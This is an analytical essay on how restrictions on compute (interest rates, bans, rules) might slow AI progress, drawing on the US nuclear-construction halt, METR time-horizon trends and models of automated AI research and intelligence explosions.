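Fear of AI might not spread the way fear of COVID-19 did in 2020, when people could see overcrowded hospitals and count the dead. The start of a takeoff could happen inside a few companies, where the main signs would be test results and faster research. Outsiders might notice new medicines and rising share prices before they noticed any danger, and experts would disagree about what the signs meant.

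Governors also had emergency powers to control disease in 2020, and courts still struck down some of their orders. They have no comparable powers over AI research. People expected the closures to last weeks, and Georgia began reopening businesses on 24 April. A halt to AI might have to last for years, and there would be no equivalent of a vaccine to end it.

Rivalry between countries would also be stronger than in the pandemic. Closing restaurants in 2020 protected a country's own people whatever its neighbours did, but a country that stopped building AI during a takeoff would still face AI from countries that continued, and any lead it held would be worth more than ever. Its government could therefore respond to the evidence that frightened voters by building faster.

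The 2020 closures also worked at once because they stopped things people were already doing. A construction ban in the middle of a takeoff would leave every existing chip running, and might take more than a year to reduce compute. To act as quickly as the closures did, a government would have to order companies to switch off data centres that hospitals, banks and its own armed forces use. In 2020, the federal list of essential workers included the people who run data centres.

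## How interest rates, siting laws and safety rules halted American nuclear building

American nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s is the closest past case of high interest rates, state bans and stricter safety rules restricting one technology at the same time. Reactors cost a lot to build and little to fuel. Construction made up about 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. Anything that raised borrowing costs or delayed a plant's opening was therefore unusually damaging.

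### Orders, cancellations and completions

Electric utilities ordered reactors by the dozen until 1974 and none between 1979 and 2003, according to the yearly figures in EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors licensed to run at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 0 | 14 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 36 |
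| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 41 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 132 |

Utilities' reactor orders fell suddenly, from 42 in 1973 to 28 in 1974 and four in 1975. The three reactors missing from the totals were unfinished in 2003, and one of them, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened in 2016.

Nuclear power kept growing after orders for new reactors ended. The number of working reactors rose from 70 in 1978 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered years earlier, and nuclear output doubled. By 2003, output had risen by another third with slightly less capacity, because the plants ran for more of the year.

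### Slower growth in electricity demand

Demand for electricity grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, and most utilities planned for that growth to continue. The 1973 oil embargo raised fuel prices and slowed the economy. From 1973 to 1982 demand grew only 2.6% a year, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

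A utility planning in 1973 for 1985 would have expected demand to reach 2.3 times its 1973 level. At the slower rate, demand reached about 1.4 times that level, so nearly three quarters of the expected growth did not happen. Even after many cancellations, the average utility's spare capacity rose from 21% above peak demand in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

Weak demand alone could stop reactor construction. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had no trouble raising money but could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors, because its new forecasts put the need for them too far in the future.

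### Money tied up for a decade

Most utilities belonged to private investors and had to borrow at market rates. The average return on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7% in 1965 to 10.3% in 1975 and 13.4% in 1980, according to EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 took 11 years to complete on average. If a utility spends $100 million evenly over ten years and borrows all of it at 5%, interest adds $29 million by the time the plant opens, compared with $96 million at 13%.

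State regulators often barred utilities from charging customers for a plant until it produced electricity, so interest accumulated with no income from the plant to cover it. Private utilities raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% in 1980. By then their shares sold for about 70% of the value of the assets behind them, so selling new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders. Many managers responded by building as little as they could.

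But much of that 13% only made up for inflation. EIA's construction-cost study found that, after inflation, the rate utilities used to calculate financing charges was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. About three quarters of the real increase in reactor costs came from using more labour, materials and equipment, and the rest from financing, longer construction and input prices that rose faster than inflation. A utility still had to pay its lenders long before inflation raised its income, so high rates could use up its cash even when the real cost of borrowing was low.

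The timing also limits how much interest rates can explain. The Federal Reserve began its harshest tightening in October 1979, after the last reactor order. That tightening may have contributed to the 48 cancellations from 1979 to 1982, but it cannot have caused the collapse in orders five years earlier.

### Safety rules before and after Three Mile Island

A reactor needed one federal permit to begin construction and another to operate. The rules multiplied in the early 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had to examine each plant's environmental effects and the alternatives to it. Larger reactors also had unforeseen safety problems, and regulators sometimes required utilities to rebuild parts they had already finished.

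In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and then required approved evacuation plans before a plant could open. Both measures delayed reactors that were nearly ready, while their owners paid interest on the construction debt.

Costs had been climbing long before the accident. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100, in 1982 dollars including financing. Utilities had expected the later group to take 68 months to build and cost $615 per kilowatt before financing, but it took 132 months and cost $2,346.

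EIA tried to measure how much of this came from regulation. Holding other factors constant, it found that costs before financing were about 9% higher for reactors started a year later. It attributed the increase to new rules, partly offset by the industry's growing experience. But EIA used the start date as a proxy for regulation, so the 9% could include the effects of anything else that changed steadily over time. Management also mattered, since utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired outside managers.

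### California's law and later state bans

In 1976 California barred new nuclear sites until the federal government settled how to reprocess used fuel and dispose of nuclear waste. The law reportedly caused the cancellation of the two-reactor Stanislaus plant and contributed to the loss of two more reactors at Sundesert. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds.

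Other states followed, including Oregon in 1980 and Illinois in 1987. By then no utility was ordering reactors, so the later bans had little immediate effect, though they could still have discouraged a revival. Several states, including Wisconsin and Kentucky, have since repealed theirs.

States also stopped six reactors by refusing to certify that they were needed. The stated reasons were not always convincing. When Wisconsin rejected the Tyrone reactor, two of its three commissioners cited weak demand, but they also ordered a study of a coal plant on the same site, about as large as the main owner's share of the reactor. Oregon's voters instead barred utilities from charging customers for plants that were not in service.

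### How much each cause mattered

EIA collected the reasons for the first 100 cancellations, from 1972 to 1982, by asking utilities and reading regulators' decisions. Many cancellations had more than one reason.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Coal or another source had become cheaper | 18 |
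| Refusal by a state | 6 |

Difficulty raising money was the only reason cited for five cancellations, while regulation was never cited alone. Regulation added years and costs to a project, which increased the interest bill and left more time for demand forecasts to fall. EIA warns that the number of mentions is an imprecise guide to importance, and a utility that had managed a project badly would have preferred to blame the economy or the regulators. But *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also lists slower demand growth first among the causes, followed by trouble with financing.

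Comparing reactors with coal plants helps separate the causes, because both faced the same slowdown in demand and the same bond market. Utilities cancelled only 39 plants that burned coal or other fossil fuels between 1972 and 1982, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. According to OTA's chapter, the real cost of a coal plant roughly tripled while that of a reactor rose more than fivefold, and coal plants took 40% to 50% less time to build. Weak demand therefore probably explains why utilities cancelled so many plants, while cost and construction time explain why most of them were nuclear. Safety rules contributed to both the cost and the delay, but nobody has established exactly how much.

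Researchers disagree about how much the Three Mile Island accident slowed American nuclear building. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it turned the public against nuclear power, halted the growth of the American fleet and held back innovation. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already had serious economic problems. Reactor orders support Hultman and Koomey, since utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the accident and later dropped or indefinitely deferred all of them. But cancellation figures cannot rule out that the accident prevented a recovery in the 1980s.

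### A halt that nobody ordered

The federal government never decided to end nuclear building. In 1989 the General Accounting Office described federal policy as keeping nuclear power available as an alternative. But the Office of Technology Assessment had already written in 1984 that nuclear power was an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". Buyers cancelled slightly under half of all the reactors they had ordered, and nearly all of these cancellations were their own decision.

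Cancelling was easier because regulators spread the losses. They usually let a utility charge its customers over several years for the money it had spent, without earning a return on it. In EIA's example of a ten-year recovery, investors bore about 28% of the cost of a cancelled plant, customers about 30%, and taxpayers the rest through lost tax revenue. An AI company that abandons a data centre can also deduct the loss from its taxes, but it has no captive customers to charge.

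No American reactor began construction between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*. Two of the reactors begun in 2013, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024.

### France and South Korea kept building

France responded to the oil shock of 1973 with a huge nuclear programme. Its state-owned utility, EDF, connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, and by 1990 nuclear power supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. The programme began with a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. Like American utilities, EDF faced high interest rates and slower growth in demand, but the state backed it and it built the same few designs many times. France built more capacity than it needed and sold the surplus electricity to its neighbours.

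South Korea opened its first reactor, also a Westinghouse design, in 1978. It had nine by 1990 and has about 26 today. In 2009 it won a contract to build four in the United Arab Emirates. South Korea's demand for electricity was growing much faster than America's, and it had little fuel of its own.

The world's nuclear capacity more than doubled in the 1980s, so American rules and bans did not stop the technology, even though the United States had developed the leading design. But the US government let Westinghouse license that design abroad, whereas it already restricts exports of AI chips. An American halt to AI building could therefore do more to limit building in other countries, if the government wanted it to.

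### How well the comparison fits AI

Reactors differ from data centres and chip factories most in construction time. Interest at 13% nearly doubles the cost of a reactor built over ten years, but it adds only about 10% to the cost of a data centre built over 18 months and about 21% to that of a chip factory built over three years. A shorter project also leaves less time for regulators to change the rules or for forecasts to go wrong.

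Data centres are vulnerable to delay in a way that reactors were not, because their chips lose value quickly. A reactor that opens a year late can still run for decades. If a finished one-gigawatt campus with $28 billion of chips installed waited a year for a permit, the chips would lose about $7 billion in value, assuming they depreciate by 25% a year. The owner would try to install them elsewhere, but a rule that delayed a data centre just before it opened could be very expensive.

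Demand for AI chips is also stronger, at least for now, than demand for new reactors was. When restrictions hit the nuclear industry, its customers needed far less new capacity than it had planned. AI companies want more chips than factories can make, so they have good reason to pay higher interest, accept stricter rules or find another site. Stronger demand is already reviving nuclear power too. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island plans to restart it, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for its data centres.

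But utilities were just as confident in 1973, when they ordered more reactors than in any other year. Two years later, orders had fallen by 90%. If AI revenue disappointed investors, high interest rates and local bans could do much more damage than in a boom, and companies might cancel projects that no government had forbidden. It would be hard to tell how much of the slowdown the restrictions had caused.

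The last difference is that a reactor has to be connected to its customers by power lines, so a French plant could not replace a cancelled one in Ohio. But Californian utilities bought shares in the Palo Verde plant in neighbouring Arizona and imported electricity from it. The halt in nuclear building reduced America's supply of nuclear electricity for decades, whereas a similar halt to data centres might move much of the computing abroad while Americans went on using it.

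## How much AI progress slows when computing power grows more slowly

An AI developer that loses chips can partly make up for them by finding better algorithms, hiring researchers or moving chips from serving customers to doing research. A restriction that halves the growth of compute might therefore slow AI progress by much less than half.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower growth in compute would slow AI progress by about half. In their model, developers use compute to improve algorithms as well as to train larger models, so a developer short of chips falls behind on both.

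### How METR measures progress

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress with the time horizon, a statistic from the research group METR. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt the same ones. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time those professionals need for tasks on which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works on them, as it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The tasks are also tidy, with clear criteria for success, and AI does worse on messier work.

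From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about six and a half months (196.5 days) for the whole period, but 4.3 months (130.8 days) for models released since 2023.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

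However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The best models made the easier progress mostly in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the faster trend since 2023.

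### The model

Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute that goes into training a model, and A the quality of the algorithms. A measures how much compute the algorithms save: if it doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the training compute. The first equation is

Y = F(A × C).

A × C is known as effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Developers test ideas in experiments, so with E for experimental compute,

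growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β.

Here k is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

If experimental compute stayed fixed, algorithms would keep improving, but A^β would rise and the growth rate would fall. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

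growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

In this model, steady algorithmic progress requires steadily growing experimental compute. When compute growth changes, algorithmic progress takes some months to settle at its new rate. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag, so they slightly overstate the early effect of a slowdown.

The last step uses the historical record. Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model this can happen only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If γ (gamma) is the power, and training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

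growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold growth, which takes two years to produce a fourfold increase. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and find that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold and the time horizon about 3.3-fold, which is a doubling every seven months. If compute grew only twofold a year, algorithms would improve about 1.9-fold, and the time horizon would double every 14 months. The seven-month result matches METR's figure, but this does not test the model, because the 3.5-fold estimate comes from the same trend. That estimate also has a very wide 95% confidence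 interval, from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

### From one-day tasks to one-month tasks

Increasing the time horizon from a working day (about 8 hours) to a working month (about 167 hours) is a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 31 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 61 months, a delay of two and a half years.

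With METR's doubling time for models since 2023, the same progress takes 19 months, or 38 if compute growth halves, so the delay falls to 19 months. The same proportional slowdown therefore causes a shorter delay when progress is faster.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the power law holds, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

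The lines were fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). The largest models did somewhat worse than predicted, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied between models. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

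Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive because it covers only two families. They also inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A bigger limitation is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the first equation but provides no evidence about the second, in which compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. Most of the disagreement about the model is over the second equation.

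### The forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. On that path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
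| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | About 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed the most because AI has to make more of the progress towards them after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest it might, AI becomes able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

Growth in computing power has not yet slowed, as the forecast assumes for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. The forecast's delays result from a later slowdown, so that part of the forecast remains untested.

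AI has improved much faster than the trend the forecast started from. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027, about two years earlier than on the old trend. Starting from 66 hours would move that date to August 2026, and starting from 5.3 hours would move it to late 2027.

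METR can no longer tell which is right, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### How much of past progress came from compute

Estimates of how fast training compute is growing are fairly close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates about fivefold growth a year for the largest models, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about fourfold.

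Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about threefold to fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *From AGI to ASI* cites a newer estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025.

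Effective compute is the product of the two, so compute's share of progress is its share of the logarithmic growth:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | Compute's share, if training compute grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 59% |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 56% |
| 6-fold | *From AGI to ASI* | 47% |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low estimate | 37% |
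| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 28% |

MIRI's estimates are the least suitable for forecasting the most advanced models. They describe how little compute a developer needs to catch up with an existing capability, which is easier because a follower can copy methods and learn from stronger models. The estimates matter more for enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that limits on compute become useless if a single consumer chip is eventually enough to train a dangerous model. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years, or in two years if efficiency grows 16-fold annually.

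A restriction on compute could affect more of AI progress than the share in the last column, because algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that it does, halving compute growth would halve the overall rate of progress. If algorithms improved at the same speed however little compute developers had, halving compute growth would affect only the 59% in the first row and slow progress by about 30%.

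Even apart from experiments, some algorithmic progress depends on compute, because certain algorithms help much more at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the Transformer helped as much as a sixfold increase in compute. With a hundred times as much compute, it helped as much as a 28-fold increase. Anyone measuring efficiency as training runs grew would see steady algorithmic progress, even though researchers had made a single discovery and then used bigger computers.

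Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better training data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from applying a few scale-dependent changes to ever larger training runs. To the extent that scale explains the gain, slower growth in compute would also slow what looks like software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions, however, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were working towards large scales. Under a lasting shortage of compute, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

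### Human and AI researchers

Experiments need people, or AI systems, to think of them and write the code. Whitfill and colleagues add researchers in an appendix. If L is the amount of research labour,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L].

α (alpha) is the weight on labour, which an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts at about 0.67. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute, and because more researchers do nothing to enlarge the training runs.

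AI can make research labour grow much faster than hiring does. If research labour grew fivefold a year and compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, AI progress would slow by about a third under the same formula. This assumes that a chip shortage would not affect the AI researchers, although they also run on chips.

The best evidence on AI's contribution comes from Anthropic, which METR investigated for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4-fold when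 the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's progress sped up as its labour accelerated, although its research compute did not grow any faster. If the pace of progress were strictly proportional to the growth rate of research compute, Anthropic could have doubled its pace only by doubling that growth rate. Davidson thinks this evidence rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, but that compute could still become one later. Davidson also attributes some of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, a way of training models through trial and reward.

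Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about what happened to compute, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and experiments use compute as well. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If Anthropic had kept research compute unchanged, doubling the pace would have taken about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and research compute would also double the pace, with compute responsible for nearly half of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%, and that this favours rules restricting research compute.

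The incentive is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a record of Anthropic's experimental compute would be. Anthropic's total spending on compute, at least, has grown faster than the world's supply. The acceleration is evidence against progress being strictly proportional to compute, but it doesn't show that compute matters little. In Tadepalli's formula, halving research compute with the same researchers would still slow software progress by 27%.

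The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a more dramatic conclusion from METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI than on the best human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software intelligence explosion by assuming in their main model that extra labour does not speed up algorithmic progress. The model would no longer apply if AI systems doing research could sustain progress on existing chips.

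### Moving chips from customers to research

The model includes only research compute, whereas a restriction limits a developer's total compute. A developer can therefore maintain the growth of its research compute for a while by serving fewer customers. Suppose a company like OpenAI, with about half of its compute in research and training, had been increasing its total compute 2.5-fold a year, and a restriction halved this growth rate, to about 1.6-fold a year. Research compute could still grow 2.5-fold in the first year if its share of the total rose from 50% to 79%. To maintain that growth, the share would have to reach 100% after 18 months, leaving no chips for customers.

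Few companies would go that far, because customers help pay for the chips. A developer that stopped at 75% could keep research on its old path for about 11 months.

Efficiency gains would make it easier for developers to both serve customers and do research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents for users grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could serve about 1.8 times as much use. A developer whose customers wanted no more than the year before could have served them with 57% of the compute it had needed then and used the rest for research. But demand has been growing quickly, and part of the efficiency gain may come from new chips, which a restriction would make scarcer.

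*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this choice during a takeoff. A company starts by giving 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to research and 5% to safety. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. AI also makes research more productive as it improves. If compute doubles every six months, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field.

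If compute doubles only once a year, half the original growth rate, the modelled takeoff lengthens from 18 months to about 22. If the company also raised research's share from 50% to 75% at the start, it would take about 19. Under the proportional model, it would take 36. The results differ because the takeoff model gives more weight to the chips a company already has and to AI's growing skill as a researcher. Its numbers are assumptions about AI that does not yet exist, but they show how a slowdown that would delay ordinary progress by years could delay a takeoff by only a few months.

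### Months of delay

For ordinary progress, the delay depends on the fraction of compute growth a restriction removes and on how long the journey would otherwise take. If T is that time and the slowdown lasts throughout,

delay = T × loss / (1 − loss),

where the loss is the fraction by which progress slows. In the proportional model this equals the fraction of compute growth lost. If algorithms continue at full speed, it is 59% of that fraction. The table applies both versions to the journey from one-day to one-month tasks.

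| Compute growth lost | Yearly growth, instead of 2.5-fold | Delay at a 7-month doubling | Delay at a 4.3-month doubling | Same, with algorithms unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3-fold | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 30% | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 31 months | 19 months | 8 months |

The local data-centre cancellations of 2026 removed at most about 6% of a year's compute growth. An American data-centre ban would remove about a quarter if half of the barred chips went abroad. Holding chip production at its 2025 level would remove a little over half of compute growth during the first two years.

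The delay grows faster than the loss of compute growth. A 50% loss delays progress about nine times as long as a 10% loss, because progress is slower and the slow period also lasts longer. The last two columns probably give the more realistic range for a restriction starting now. Experiments and scale-dependent algorithms raise the estimate, while AI researchers lower it.

All these figures assume that compute grows slowly for the whole period they cover, which could last more than three years at the 4.3-month doubling time. A shorter restriction would cause less delay. If compute growth halved for one year and then returned to its old rate, AI would be about six months behind under the proportional model, even if developers never caught up.

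## Whether a takeoff could continue on a fixed stock of chips

If compute stopped growing, AI might still be able to go on improving itself on the chips already in operation, in which case a restriction could slow a fast takeoff but couldn't stop it. Or each improvement might need more chips than the last, and the takeoff would die down without them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI. That trend points to AI designing its own successor "given enough compute", but nobody knows how much compute that would take.

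### How AI research could feed itself

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers build better AI researchers, can run quickly because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

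The automated workforce could be far larger than the human one at the leading companies, which employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI matched the best human researchers and took no more computing power to run than it does today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers. Chan and colleagues think the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

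Most inventions that help their own inventors don't cause explosive progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier. It must have helped Xerox's engineers a little as they developed the next model, but the effect soon faded. The effect could fade in AI research too, if the first automated researchers built successors that performed twice as well as they did, and those successors then achieved only a 1.5-fold improvement.

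The main force against the loop is that ideas get harder to find. If A is the quality of AI software and R is the amount of research labour, a common model is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β.

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for algorithms, with labour in place of experimental compute. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets more AI researchers run on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

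Estimates of the ratio λ/β for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas include ratios below 1.

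These estimates are least reliable for a world with restrictions. They come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress counted as researchers' work may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues accept that the ratio would be lower if compute were fixed.

The loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that it would sustain itself if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, after a gain of about 16 points, which works out at 9% per point. They probably overestimated the benefit, but the benefit per point has also been rising. In a note on the paper, two of its authors list reasons why an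 acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, experiments and training compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming (METR (2026)).

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If 20 million automated researchers had to share the experiments that a few thousand people run now, most of them might have little to do.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one makes adding more of the other nearly useless.

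| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the researchers and the same compute | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

*(Research effort starts at 1, with equal weights on researchers and compute.)*

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

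Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It rose steeply, which gives an elasticity of 2.58 and means that, by this measure, researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

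But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to their size needed more compute each year. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu count how many of these frontier-scale experiments a company could afford. The cost of one rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they could easily have replaced experiments with people, that share would have shrunk. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this measure, researchers and experiments are almost perfect complements.

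Neither result is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but it depends heavily on a guess that research compute was always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, and their guess implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that a third was far too low. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the years, though a constant error would not affect it.

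Whether a takeoff could continue on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Developers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. If AI researchers kept getting better at this, they could keep getting more information from the same chips. But if some ideas can only be judged at full scale, researchers would still need large experiments to test them, and the fixed stock of chips would limit how many they could run.

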